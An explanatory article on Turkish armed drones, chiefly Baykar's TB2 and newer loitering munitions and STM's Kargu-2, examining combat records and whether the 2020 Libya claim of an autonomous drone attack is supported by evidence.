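# Baykar, Turkish drones and the debate on lethal autonomous weapons

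## What did Baykar's TB2 do in combat, and who decided when it fired?

Baykar is a privately owned Turkish company that makes armed drones. Its best-known aircraft, the Bayraktar TB2, is a slow propeller-driven drone that has a 12-metre wingspan, carries up to four small guided weapons and costs less than $5 million. It became famous through the wars in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Özdemir Bayraktar founded the firm in 1984, and at first it made car parts. According to *TB2 Bayraktar* (Péria-Peigné, 2023), his son Selçuk turned it towards drones, beginning with a hand-launched observation aircraft in 2004. The unarmed TB1 won a Turkish military tender in 2007. The TB2 was developed from it, first flew in 2014 and went into action against Kurdish militants in Türkiye in 2016. Selçuk married a daughter of President Erdoğan the same year.

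Turkish drones come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons, largely because of the Kargu-2, a flying bomb much smaller than the TB2 and made by another Turkish company, STM. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous, because it attacks without approval while a person watches and can stop it. Some analysts use a narrower definition. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for a machine that can also tell legitimate targets from others and break off an attack that would do disproportionate harm to civilians. That definition would exclude a crude device that dives at anything warm,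 which is strange because crude devices are the main worry in the debate.

The TB2 is a remotely piloted drone with a human in the loop. Software does much of the flying, but the drone is not autonomous under either interpretation.

### One strike, from take-off to damage assessment

The crew sits in a shelter on the back of a truck. The Guardian's *Bayraktar TB2 drone* (2022) describes a crew of three, including a pilot and a payload operator, who works the camera and the laser. Baykar's own description, *Bayraktar TB2*, advertises "fully autonomous" taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, and the word "autonomous" refers to these functions. Software handles the take-off and keeps the TB2 on its route to the target area, without GPS if necessary, while the pilot supervises and can send it elsewhere.

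Once the TB2 is over the area, the payload operator searches the ground with a daylight and infrared camera, and the crew decides whether an object on the screen is, for example, a howitzer or a tractor. The eight "advanced features" Baykar lists for the TB2 all concern flight, navigation or backup hardware, and none picks out targets.

The *Turkish Defence Industry Product Catalogue*, published by SSB, the Turkish government's procurement agency, describes targeting by a laser designator on board the aircraft. The operator points an invisible beam at the target, and the weapon steers towards the reflected spot. Thompson's *Cleared hot* describes how, on the American Predator and Reaper, the pilot squeezes the trigger and the sensor operator keeps the crosshairs on the target until impact. The TB2's station has the same two seats, but Baykar does not specify which crew member releases the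 weapon. After release, the bomb corrects its own course towards a spot that a person chose. The crew then judges the damage through the same camera. The public usually sees recordings from this camera. Janes' *Ukraine uses Bayraktar TB2 in anger* describes a recording from 26 October 2021, in which three people operate a separatist howitzer in Donbas before the weapon arrives.

All of this depends on the data link, the radio connection between the aircraft and the truck. Péria-Peigné gives its range as 150 kilometres and The Guardian as about 300. The two figures may be from different dates, since *Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones* (Düz, 2021) mentions reports that the range doubled in October 2019. In 2020 Baykar unveiled a variant, the TB2S, which crews can control by satellite, according to the defence publisher Shephard.

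According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, uncrewed aircraft that lose their link generally follow pre-programmed procedures, which vary by manufacturer, until the signal returns or the flight ends safely. Baykar's description does not include the TB2's procedure. The TB2 can navigate without GPS and land without help from the ground, so it could presumably fly itself home. With the capabilities Baykar describes, it could not continue an attack, because the people who identify the target would no longer see the picture from the aircraft and could not send it the command to fire.

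Link failure was a practical problem. Péria-Peigné reports that during the purges after the attempted coup of 2016, the Turkish government removed several officers who had criticised the reliability of the TB2's command link. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) cites a report that jamming brought down nine Azerbaijani drones near a Russian base in Armenia during the Karabakh war. It also cites an Armenian general who said that a Russian jamming system had worked for several days, but left open whether it had downed any aircraft.

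### Libya, Idlib, Karabakh, Ukraine

Most of the numbers in circulation come from Oryx, a group of independent researchers who collect photographs and videos of wrecked equipment. *A Monument of Victory* (2021), a list that Oryx kept updating, credits the TB2 with 884 destroyed targets in eight theatres of war, including 134 tanks, 48 surface-to-air missile systems and 309 items classed only as vehicles. For some entries, the only footage was taken from the ground, and the evidence that a drone was involved comes from witnesses. The list leaves out strikes on people, Kurdish commanders' cars, ammunition stores and buildings. The true number of strikes is therefore higher, and the list does not show how many people the TB2 has killed.

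In Libya the TB2 supported the UN-backed government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army, and its early losses were heavy. Air strikes destroyed two TB2s at Misrata on 6 and 7 June 2019, and enemy fire brought down a third on 30 June, according to the Panel of Experts on Libya, independent investigators who report to the UN Security Council on sanctions breaches. Binnie summarised the panel's findings in *Turkish UAVs suffer high attrition in Libya*. Cargo manifests from May and June covered parts for at least three complete aircraft, so these losses were a large share of a small fleet. UN figures cited by Barrie and colleagues for the period up to 2019 attribute more than 800 drone attacks to Haftar's side, which had Chinese-made aircraft from the United Arab Emirates, and 280 to Tripoli's.

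The balance shifted after Türkiye and the Tripoli government signed a military accord in November 2019. More TB2s arrived, but Barrie and colleagues consider the air defences that Türkiye set up around Tripoli more important, because these protected the drones' ground stations from attack. They also say Türkiye operated the TB2s, which would mean Türkiye decided when they fired. Reports from the fighting around the al-Watiya air base in May 2020 credited the drones with destroying up to ten Pantsir-S1s, Russian-made vehicles that carry anti-aircraft guns and short-range missiles. The drones hit some Pantsirs while they were moving or parked in shelters, but open-source analysts at T-Intelligence identified a video in which one Pantsir's radar is plainly turning when the weapon hits. The Tripoli side lost at least 18 drones over the war, most of them TB2s.

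The campaign in Idlib, in north-western Syria, was much shorter. After air strikes killed 34 Turkish soldiers there on 27 February 2020, Türkiye responded with a fleet of reportedly just over 100 drones, made up of TB2s and Anka-S drones from the rival firm Turkish Aerospace Industries. The Turkish military said the targets it destroyed included 151 tanks, 47 howitzers and eight air defence systems. These are Türkiye's own figures, and they do not show how many targets the TB2 destroyed. Hecht believes Syrian losses were far smaller, and notes that Syrian forces recovered within 24 to 48 hours, stopped the rebel attack that the drones were supporting and retook the lost ground. Nobody has published a reliable figure for Turkish drone losses. Barrie and colleagues say only that all sides together probably lost more than 100 drones over the whole Syrian war.

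The TB2 became famous in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan had bought about 20 of them shortly before it attacked Armenian forces that September, and Barrie and colleagues mention unconfirmed speculation that Turkish personnel flew some of them. After the war, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, published a list of destroyed Armenian equipment, which Hecht compared with Oryx's photographs. The photographs cover nearly 60 per cent of what Aliyev claimed. Drones destroyed three quarters of the items photographed, with 563 certain kills, or about 13 a day over 44 days. Most of these targets were behind the front. Artillery made up 38 per cent of them, trucks 28 per cent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 per cent.

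It is harder to establish how many of the 563 to credit to the TB2. Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle an area until a target appears and then dive into it, and TB2 cameras filmed some of their strikes. Fighter Sweep, a military news site, cites an Oryx count that credits the TB2 alone with more than 90 T-72 tanks and 22 surface-to-air missile systems, but the videos can't really support a count that precise. Armenpress' *Artsakh downs another Turkish Bayraktar TB2 UAV* reported the Armenian prime minister's claim that nearly a dozen TB2s had been shot down by 19 October. Armenia's final claim, made without evidence, was 264 drones of all kinds. Barrie and colleagues count at least 22 destroyed and four captured.

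In Ukraine the TB2 faced a far stronger opponent and did well for some weeks. It struck Russian columns on the road to Kyiv and later vessels around Snake Island in the Black Sea. Shephard's *TB2 enrages Russia and reiterates its value to Ukraine* notes that Ukraine published only a few of its successful strikes, for reasons of secrecy. A count of targets from video is therefore a minimum. Russian claims of drones destroyed, by contrast, are too high. On 13 March 2022 Russia's defence ministry announced that it had destroyed 128 Ukrainian drones. Armada International's *Ukraine’s Unmanned Air War* observed that this would have included the entire known fleet of 50-odd TB2s. But Drone Wars' *Military drone crash update* (2022) records further TB2s shot down on 17 March, 30 March and 2 April, so Ukraine still had some after the announcement.

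Counts based on visual evidence are lower. The online list *Aircraft Losses during Ukraine-Russia war* has images confirming that six TB2s had been destroyed by late April 2022. TWZ's *Ukraine's TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again* (2025) cites an Oryx count of at least 26 and dates it to March 2022. That date conflicts with the April count of six, so the figure probably comes from a later month. Oryx's *List of Aircraft Losses* (2022) includes aerial losses only if there is a photograph, a video or a pilot's death notice, and says the real number is probably significantly higher.

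Ukraine had largely stopped using the TB2 for attacks by 2023. Russia had got its jammers and layered missile defences working, and an aircraft that cruises at 130 kilometres an hour does not survive long within their reach. Péria-Peigné puts the life of a tactical drone in Ukraine at about ten sorties. The strikes resumed in the summer of 2025, against boats and landing craft off the Kherson coast, after Ukraine had spent months destroying Russian radars and missile launchers in Crimea and Kherson. They remained rare, and when TB2s hit two small Russian boats in June 2026, Satam (2026), in *Ukraine’s Bayraktar TB-2 Breaks Hiatus and Destroys Russian Boats*, described the drone as nearly absent from the battlefield until then.

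### Did the TB2 transform warfare?

In a report for SETA, a think tank in Ankara, Düz writes that Turkish drones showed advanced air defences to be "archaic" in Libya, Idlib, Karabakh and Ukraine, and calls their part in the defeat of Armenia's air defences "a great leap in modern warfare". Agil Rustamzade, an Azerbaijani military expert whom Düz interviewed, estimates that drones destroyed 63 per cent of Armenia's military equipment. Oryx makes a similar argument and rejects the excuse that Armenia was simply badly armed, on the grounds that the TB2 had also beaten modern Russian-made systems such as the Buk-M2 and the Tor-M2.

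Hecht's answer starts with those systems. Armenia apparently had six Tors for all of mountainous Karabakh, and used them singly, so they could not cover one another. Most of the other systems were older. Some had a shorter range than the TB2's missiles, and others had radars built to find bigger and faster aircraft. Azerbaijan's infantry still had to fight its way forward, with at least 2,900 killed. Barrie and colleagues note that drones played little part in the battle for Shusha, the hill town that fell two days before the ceasefire, because of bad weather. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded as it did without drones, but also that a well-run conventional air force would have done at least as well. The lower price is new, and it lets states that could never afford such an air force buy part of one.

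Much of the evidence in the SETA report weakens its own headline. Feridun Tasdan, another of Düz's interviewees, attributes the success of the Idlib campaign to drones working with aircraft that located Syrian radars and ground stations that jammed them. He thinks the operation would have been very risky without this support. On Ukraine, Düz writes that in the first weeks Russia flew few air patrols, did little jamming and let columns advance beyond their own missile cover. Düz also describes the TB2 as a spotter for artillery, and in one case it passed on the coordinates of a target 48 kilometres away. In that role the artillery destroys the target, and an ordinary observation drone can do the same job as the TB2. Russian-backed forces had been shelling Ukrainian positions within 15 minutes of a drone sighting since 2014, without using armed drones.

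Ukraine comes closest to a controlled comparison. The aircraft and its crew-and-truck setup stayed much the same, while the air defences it faced changed. They were disorganised at first, then began to work, and were later damaged along one stretch of coast. The TB2 became less useful as an attacker once the defences worked, and more useful again where they were damaged. This fits Hecht's account much better than the claim that the drone had made air defences obsolete.

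Crews chose the targets in all four wars, so the TB2's combat record is of limited use in the debate about autonomy. It does show where human control is physically weak. Crews control a TB2 from a truck through a radio signal, and forces facing drones have targeted both. Haftar's forces attacked ground stations in Libya, and Russian-backed forces in Donbas traced Ukrainian drone stations by intercepting their data links. An aircraft that could finish an attack after losing its link would be harder to stop, so armed forces have reason to want one regardless of how well software identifies targets. The four wars provide no baseline for judging whether such software would make more mistakes than a crew. Azerbaijan released only its hits, and the most careful public tally excludes human casualties.

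## Did a Turkish drone choose its own targets in Libya in 2020?

Nobody has shown publicly that a Turkish drone chose its own targets in Libya in 2020. The suspicion rests mainly on two sentences about the Kargu-2 drone that the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya published in March 2021. The Kargu-2 is made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company separate from Baykar. The panel described it as able to attack without a data link, unlike Baykar's TB2.

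### What STM advertised

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor loitering munition that one soldier can carry. It weighs about 7 kilograms, including a warhead of just over one kilogram, and can fly for roughly half an hour within 5 to 10 kilometres of its operator. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, classes it as an anti-personnel weapon in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Its charge explodes close to the target, which keeps the blast area small.

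STM offered the Kargu-2 with a manual mode and an autonomous mode. It advertised that the autonomous mode used "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could respond to fixed or moving targets, such as vehicles and persons. A promotional video shows a Kargu-2 homing in on a target and exploding among mannequins, according to Project Ploughshares' *Kargu-2 debate raises awareness of autonomous weapons*. Murat İkinci, a former general manager of STM, said every Kargu-2 had facial recognition.

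None of this shows whether an operator or the software picks the target, because a brochure could use "autonomous" in either case. To attack, the Kargu-2 has to fly to an area, recognise objects in its camera image, select one and dive into it. If software flies the drone and labels a shape as a person, but an operator then approves the attack, there is a human in the loop. If the software also selects the person, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

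### Paragraph 63

The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), document S/2021/229, is 548 pages long and discusses the Kargu-2 in little more than part of one paragraph, a table row and a one-page annex.

Paragraph 63 concerns the offensive that the Tripoli government announced on 27 March 2020. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged". The attackers were "unmanned combat aerial vehicles", meaning remotely piloted drones like the TB2, "or" they were "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

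Read literally, the first sentence would be true even if TB2s had carried out every attack. "Remotely engaged" fits a weapon that an operator controls by radio at least as well as one without an operator. The second sentence describes how the weapons were set up, but the panel doesn't mention any occasion when one of them attacked with the link off.

In paragraph 64 the panel writes that retreating units faced "continual harassment" from combat drones "and" autonomous weapons, so it evidently believed that both took part. But the table that lists the Kargu-2 also lists a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radar, so a general statement about autonomous weapons in Libya could refer to either.

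The sourcing is just as general. The Panel of Experts gave one list of sources for its whole six-paragraph account of how the war turned: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, social media commentary and its own analysis. A reader cannot tell which of these supports the sentence on programming. Annex 30, the page on the Kargu-2, is one of the infographics the panel used to document arms deliveries, and in its title the panel calls the weapon simply a "loitering munition".

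The panel was far more specific elsewhere in its report. It listed 101 suspicious flights by a single cargo airline, and for an air strike on Tripoli's military academy it attached a technical report that identified the missile from its fragments. For the Kargu-2, it gave no place or date of attack and identified no victim. The panel may have left out these details because delivering the weapon broke the arms embargo on Libya however it was used, so the panel did not need to establish whether a person or the weapon had chosen the targets.

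### How much of the story has evidence behind it

The popular version of the story combines four claims: that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, that someone used it in autonomous mode, that it struck people, and that it killed at least one of them.

There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. The Panel of Experts recorded a transfer of Kargu-2s to the Tripoli side, held Türkiye responsible and dated the identification to 27 May 2020. In the same paragraph, 63, it wrote that another Turkish drone, the Anka-S, was "probably" in use, but it did not use that word for the Kargu-2. STM and Turkish officials later disputed how the weapon attacks, which is a separate question from whether it was in Libya.

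The only evidence of autonomous use is the sentence about programming. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone warfare researcher who did much to publicise the case, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the weapon was capable of autonomous use, but added, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people."

The evidence that a Kargu-2 struck people is indirect. The panel wrote that convoys and retreating troops came under attack, but it did not separate the Kargu-2's attacks from those of other drones. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

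No evidence has appeared that a Kargu-2 has killed anyone. The panel gave no casualty figure for these attacks. The phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 refers to Pantsir air defence systems, but James Vincent applied it to Haftar's troops in an otherwise careful article for The Verge. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints that article as teaching material for students of the law of war. Pantsirs have crews, so some of the strikes on them presumably killed people, but the panel attributed those strikes to combat drones and autonomous weapons together.

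### From "quite possibly" to "all on its own"

The passage went largely unnoticed for two months. In May 2021 Kallenborn wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in an article titled "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly" (the title is recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 121*). David Hambling covered it for New Scientist the same month. In his opening lines, reproduced in a post on the forum Future Timeline, he wrote that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously and that it was unclear whether there were any casualties.

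Coverage soon became less cautious. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun*, from 29 May, opens by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and adds "if confirmed" in the next sentence. On 1 June the technology site CNET ran the headline "Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own". The excerpt in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* quotes the panel's sentence without the words "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which removes the possibility that piloted drones carried out the attack.

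Some outlets' headlines made stronger claims than their articles. The text of WRVO's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, makes clear that the panel had not said anyone was killed. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) mentions a killing in the headline, qualified by "possibly". The Daily Star's column *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* quotes the panel as using the words "autonomous mode", which do not appear in paragraph 63.

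Most of the coverage also dated the attack to March 2020, including Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). Hearne's *Terminators* (2025) still presented the story as established fact, and set it in Tripoli on 27 March, the day the prime minister announced the offensive. The panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 attack, and Haftar's forces did not leave the outskirts of Tripoli until early June.

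### STM's denial

STM did not respond to The New York Times' request for comment for *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), and the UN declined to discuss the panel's work. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, then told Nikkei Asia, in an interview that The EurAsian Times summarised, that an operator has to press a button before the Kargu-2 attacks and can cancel at any time until it strikes. He said the autonomous technology was for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. "We are not there yet," he said of machines with more autonomy.

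The Turkish government supported this account. İsmail Demir, then head of its defence procurement agency, argued in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order to attack, so nothing of the kind could have happened. A Turkish delegate told other states the same summer that the panel was wrong and the Kargu-2 was remotely controlled. The delegate was speaking in informal talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares cautions that statements in such talks may not represent a government's official position.

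Güleryüz's description of a weapon with a human in the loop is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that STM was selling the product with an autonomous mode for use against people and vehicles, unless "autonomous" referred roughly to flying, as it does in Baykar's description of the TB2. STM either exaggerated the weapon's autonomy in its advertising or played it down in its denial. It had an obvious reason to exaggerate when it was looking for customers, and to play the weapon down when it was facing headlines about killer robots.

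Demir's argument has a different weakness. It relies on Turkish military procedure, but the panel never established whether Turkish soldiers or Libyan fighters were operating the Kargu-2s. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that Demir also acknowledged that Turkish platforms can carry the technology.

### Would it have been new?

Several specialists could not see why the story had become so big. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that loitering munitions had already been used in several other conflicts, that their makers often claimed they could act autonomously, and that Libya did not seem groundbreaking. The standard precedent is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours, searching for emissions from air defence radars, and it dives on any radar it finds.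 The manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon, though Vincent noted that a loose enough definition of that term would also include land mines.

Kallenborn answered that the type of target matters. A Harpy looks for radar, so it would not mistake a child walking down the street for a target, but software that classifies camera images could take the child for a soldier, or a farmer's rake for a gun. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lends this some support. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. Manufacturers advertise most of the types in use as needing an operator's approval for each strike. Bode and Watts add that it is unclear whether anyone has ever fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode, so it is a weaker precedent than the sceptics suggest.

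Weapons that can find their own targets are decades old, as the sceptics say. Kallenborn was right that a weapon that picked out people by their appearance would have been a real change. But the panel did not say what kind of target the Kargu-2's software was searching for in Libya, or whether it was searching for targets at all.

### Could anyone have checked?

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that it was "impossible to say" whether the Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, also published by Defense One (2021), explains why more detail from the panel might not have helped. A person on the ground sees the same drone whether or not an operator is connected to it. A manufacturer's claims about artificial intelligence are often no more credible than a government's assurance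 that a human is always in the loop. Even taking the weapon apart does not always reveal what it can do.

UNIDIR guessed that the drones could recognise moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or apply the law of war. It therefore called them "probably not quite killer robots". That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of autonomy, because under the ordinary definition a drone that dives at the first person-shaped object it detects is autonomous. If the Kargu-2 only tracked a target that an operator had already marked, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile, and even then it would not have needed a data link for the final dive.

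By 2025 Kallenborn was more hopeful about investigating such cases afterwards. A drone found to have no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted on its own, while one without a chip suited to artificial intelligence probably did not. Investigators could also intercept orders, look for flight logs and stored video, or check whether the weapons reacted faster than a person could. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so none of these methods is certain to work.

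The Kargu-2 would be hard to assess with these methods. According to STM, it takes commands from an operator and also processes images on board, so both of the clear hardware tests would be inconclusive. Its mode was a setting, and only a log, a recording or a witness could show which mode was on during a given attack. If the drone explodes at the end of its flight, there is little chance of recovering a log or recording.

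### Does the case matter if nobody can prove it?

Nasu, writing for the Lieber Institute at West Point, considers the argument over a first autonomous killing "misguided". The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who is surrendering, wounded or sick, but it does not require a human decision at the moment of each strike. A commander can largely solve the problem of distinguishing fighters from civilians by sending the drone only where no civilians are expected.

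Retreating troops illustrate the second, harder problem. They remain lawful targets, but some will be injured or trying to surrender. Nasu suggests that a camera might detect a dropped rifle but may miss an internal injury, and an injured soldier may be unable to throw the rifle away. Knowingly using a weapon that cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which is illegal. Nasu sees no gap in accountability, because commanders are responsible for any weapon they launch.

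Whether the commander took enough precautions is a better question for investigators than who was first, but it is no easier to answer. The precautions needed depend on how often the software is wrong, and there are no public figures on how reliably the Kargu-2 distinguishes fighters from civilians. The panel also did not record where the drones flew or who else was on the road.

Nasu is also sceptical of a treaty banning such weapons, and asks why a drone that hits only fighters would be less humane than artillery that hits everyone nearby. Campaigners for a ban drew the opposite lesson from Libya. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, conceded that nobody knew whether the Kargu-2 had acted autonomously or harmed anyone, but valued the episode for making the public aware of a subject previously confined to a few specialists. It hoped this would put pressure on governments.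 World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* took a similar view, but pointed out that the panel had been criticising Türkiye for sending arms at all.

It is risky to build a campaign on an example that may turn out to be wrong. UNIDIR's argument for taking the case seriously is stronger because it assumes less. If a drone with image recognition was used in war even though it was probably unreliable, the first users of autonomous weapons are likely to be forces that tolerate errors, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in developing the technology.

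The evidence has not improved since. Adrian Wilkinson, one of the six experts who signed the 2021 report, remained the panel's arms expert until 2023, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Adrian Wilkinson*. Neither the panel nor its former members appear to have published the basis for paragraph 63, and STM does not appear to have released any records of the weapon's use. In June 2026 New Scientist, which had helped to launch the Libya story, again claimed a first in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). In the article, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry describes a test two years earlier, about four years after the fighting around Tripoli, with drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

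## Are Baykar's newer aircraft taking over the decision to attack?

There is no public evidence that a Baykar aircraft has chosen and attacked a target without a person's approval. The newer ones take off, navigate and hold formation by themselves. Baykar says that some also detect targets, but it has not explained who then approves the attack. Human approval is most in doubt for the cheap loitering munitions Baykar unveiled in 2026, which may already qualify as autonomous weapons.

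### Functions that only concern flying

Baykar and the journalists who cover it use "autonomous" for at least six functions: taking off and landing, navigating without satellite signals, flying in formation, detecting targets, choosing targets and releasing weapons. Under the usual definition, only the last two determine whether a weapon is autonomous.

The original TB2 could already take off and land automatically. Baykar's *Flawless Performance by Bayraktar TB3 UCAV in the Harsh Conditions* (2026) reports that the TB3, a model that can operate from short decks, took off by itself from the Turkish warship Anadolu during a NATO exercise in the Baltic.

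Navigation without satellite signals is a newer capability. The K2, the largest of the loitering munitions, finds its position by comparing camera images with stored terrain data. It stayed on course in trials with simulated jamming, according to Army Recognition's *Türkiye's Baykar K2 Kamikaze drone outclasses Iranian Shahed with AI swarm* (2026).

Baykar has demonstrated formation flight several times. Five K2s flew together in March 2026 and ten on 1 August. Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chairman, called the August flight an "autonomous swarm" test, but Quwa's *Baykar Doubles K2 Kamikaze Drone Swarm to Ten Aircraft* (2026) notes that it showed only that the aircraft can keep their positions relative to one another. Two prototypes of the Kızılelma, Baykar's uncrewed jet fighter, had also flown in formation on 27 December 2025 and patrolled a predefined route. That test involved no combat,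 but Baykar's *Bayraktar Kızılelma Performs Formation Flight Using Smart Fleet Autonomy* (2025) calls the software an "autonomous combat pilot".

A person could still approve every strike by an aircraft that did all of this alone.

### Target detection on the TB2

In February 2025 Baykar presented the TB2T-AI, a TB2 with a turbo engine and three AI computers. It climbs above 30,000 feet, nearly twice the operating altitude of the older model. EurAsian Times' *As AI-Drones Start Killing Human Soldiers, Bayraktar Unveils TB2T-AI UAV* reports that it navigates by the terrain, recognises runways, returns to base by itself in an emergency, and analyses targets "for detection and identification".

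The crew of the original TB2 had to identify targets by eye. The new software can apparently suggest identifications, which the crew can reject. Nothing in the published description indicates that the aircraft can release a weapon by itself, so it is still a remotely piloted drone with a human in the loop. The risk is that crews will start accepting the software's suggestions without checking them.

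### Loitering munitions that outrange their radio links

Baykar announced three loitering munitions in the spring of 2026. The figures in the table come from Army Recognition, Baykar's *Mızrak Intelligent Loitering Munition to Debut at SAHA 2026* (2026) and Valpolini (2026), in *Saha Expo 2026*. The prices are estimates from outside Baykar.

| | K2 | Mızrak | Sivrisinek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 800 kg | 200 kg | 76–78 kg |
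| Payload | 200 kg | 40 kg | 20 kg |
| Range | over 2,000 km | over 1,000 km | 900–1,000 km |
| Direct radio link | over 100 km | over 80 km | no figure |
| Estimated price | $60,000–100,000 | no figure | $25,000–30,000 |

The K2 and the Mızrak can fly more than ten times as far as their direct radio links reach. A satellite link is optional on both, and another drone can relay the signal. Without a satellite link or a relay, no operator can approve a strike beyond radio range. The weapon then has to hit a place that someone chose before launch or find a target by itself.

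According to Army Recognition, the K2 can attack by flying to programmed coordinates or by locking on to an object with its camera. A K2 sent to coordinates is no more autonomous than a cruise missile, because a person has already picked the target. When it uses the camera, its autonomy depends on whether an operator or the software picks the object, as it did for the Kargu-2.

Army Recognition reports that the K2 can carry out "engagement decisions" by itself "within predefined rules" while operators supervise, possibly from a TB2. That would be a human on the loop. But the article does not attribute this to Baykar, whose own wording is vaguer. In its announcement of a demonstration on 17 April 2026, Baykar (2026) listed "automatic target detection, and strike capabilities". Because of the comma, "automatic" clearly applies only to the detection. TRT World's *Türkiye's Baykar rolls out next-generation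 homegrown AI-powered drones* (2026) reported this as a swarm carrying out "autonomous target detection and strikes".

Five K2s and ten Sivrisineks took part in the demonstration, while a TB2, a TB3 and the larger Akıncı drone filmed from above. According to Daily Sabah, the Sivrisineks dived on designated coordinates, and one K2 began a dive and broke it off. A weapon doesn't need to detect anything to dive on coordinates. The aborted dive shows that an attack can be called off late, but an operator could have ordered the K2 to break off, or the move could have been scripted.

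Descriptions of the Sivrisinek conflict more directly. Valpolini writes that it and the Mızrak have "full autonomy" and can "find and engage targets". According to Janes (2026), the camera on the Sivrisinek's nose "enables the operator to find targets during flight". Both could be true if the weapon has two modes, as STM advertised for the Kargu-2. Valpolini also reports that only one of the two Sivrisinek versions carries the AI-assisted camera, so the cheaper version without it presumably just flies to coordinates.

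A harder case came in May 2026, at the Turkish armed forces' EFES exercise. An Akıncı located a mobile communications centre, and a mixed group of drones, including K2s and Sivrisineks, then attacked it from several directions. *Fire, Steel and Code* (Lionel, 2026) calls the sequence "almost entirely autonomous from detection to strike", but does not explain who assigned the target. At the same exercise, STM's general manager said that twenty Kargus had flown on a single trigger activation. Whoever pulled the trigger made a decision, but it could have been a decision about twenty individual targets only if people had picked them all beforehand.

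None of these munitions is known to have been used in combat. In August, Quwa noted that neither Baykar nor the Turkish procurement agency had announced a production contract, a Turkish order or a foreign buyer for the K2.

### Kızılelma's tests show that it can hit things

The Kızılelma is an uncrewed jet about 15 metres long that first flew in December 2022. On 29 November 2025, off Sinop on the Black Sea coast, its fifth prototype shot down a jet-powered target with a Gökdoğan air-to-air missile from beyond visual range. Baykar says no uncrewed fighter had done this before. *Turkey's Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that five F-16s flew in formation with the Kızılelma.

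The test showed that the aircraft's radar can find and track a fast target and that a missile launched from the aircraft can hit it. It could not show whether software can choose between targets, because the target had been launched for the test. Neither Baykar nor Yaylali says who approved the shot. Janes reports that the data link and the system for telling friend from foe were both active, so an operator could have approved it. Having an operator on the ground approve the shot, rather than a pilot, also sacrifices less judgment here than in a strike on people, because a pilot firing beyond visual range cannot see the other aircraft either and relies on the same radar and identification signals.

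Three weapon tests followed in July 2026. On the 11th, a production aircraft hit a target at sea with a supersonic Jet-230 missile from more than 120 kilometres away, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bayraktar KIZILELMA süpersonik füze ile vurdu*. On the 25th and 28th, it dropped two types of guided bomb from its internal weapons bay, where carrying them keeps its radar signature low. Baykar's *Kızılelma Successfully Completes First Firing Tests from Its Internal Weapons Bay* (2026) reports direct hits on "designated targets", so someone had chosen the targets before the bombs fell, as one would expect on a test range. Baykar does not say whether an operator also gave the command to release the bombs.

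In other tests, a person was firmly in charge. Jennings (2026) reports in *Baykar, Leonardo demonstrate CUC-T under K-Swarm programme* that in May 2026 an operator aboard an M-346FA, a crewed light combat jet made by the Italian company Leonardo, took control of a Kızılelma in flight. An operator in a cockpit is closer to the aircraft than one at a ground station, which makes the link between them harder to jam.

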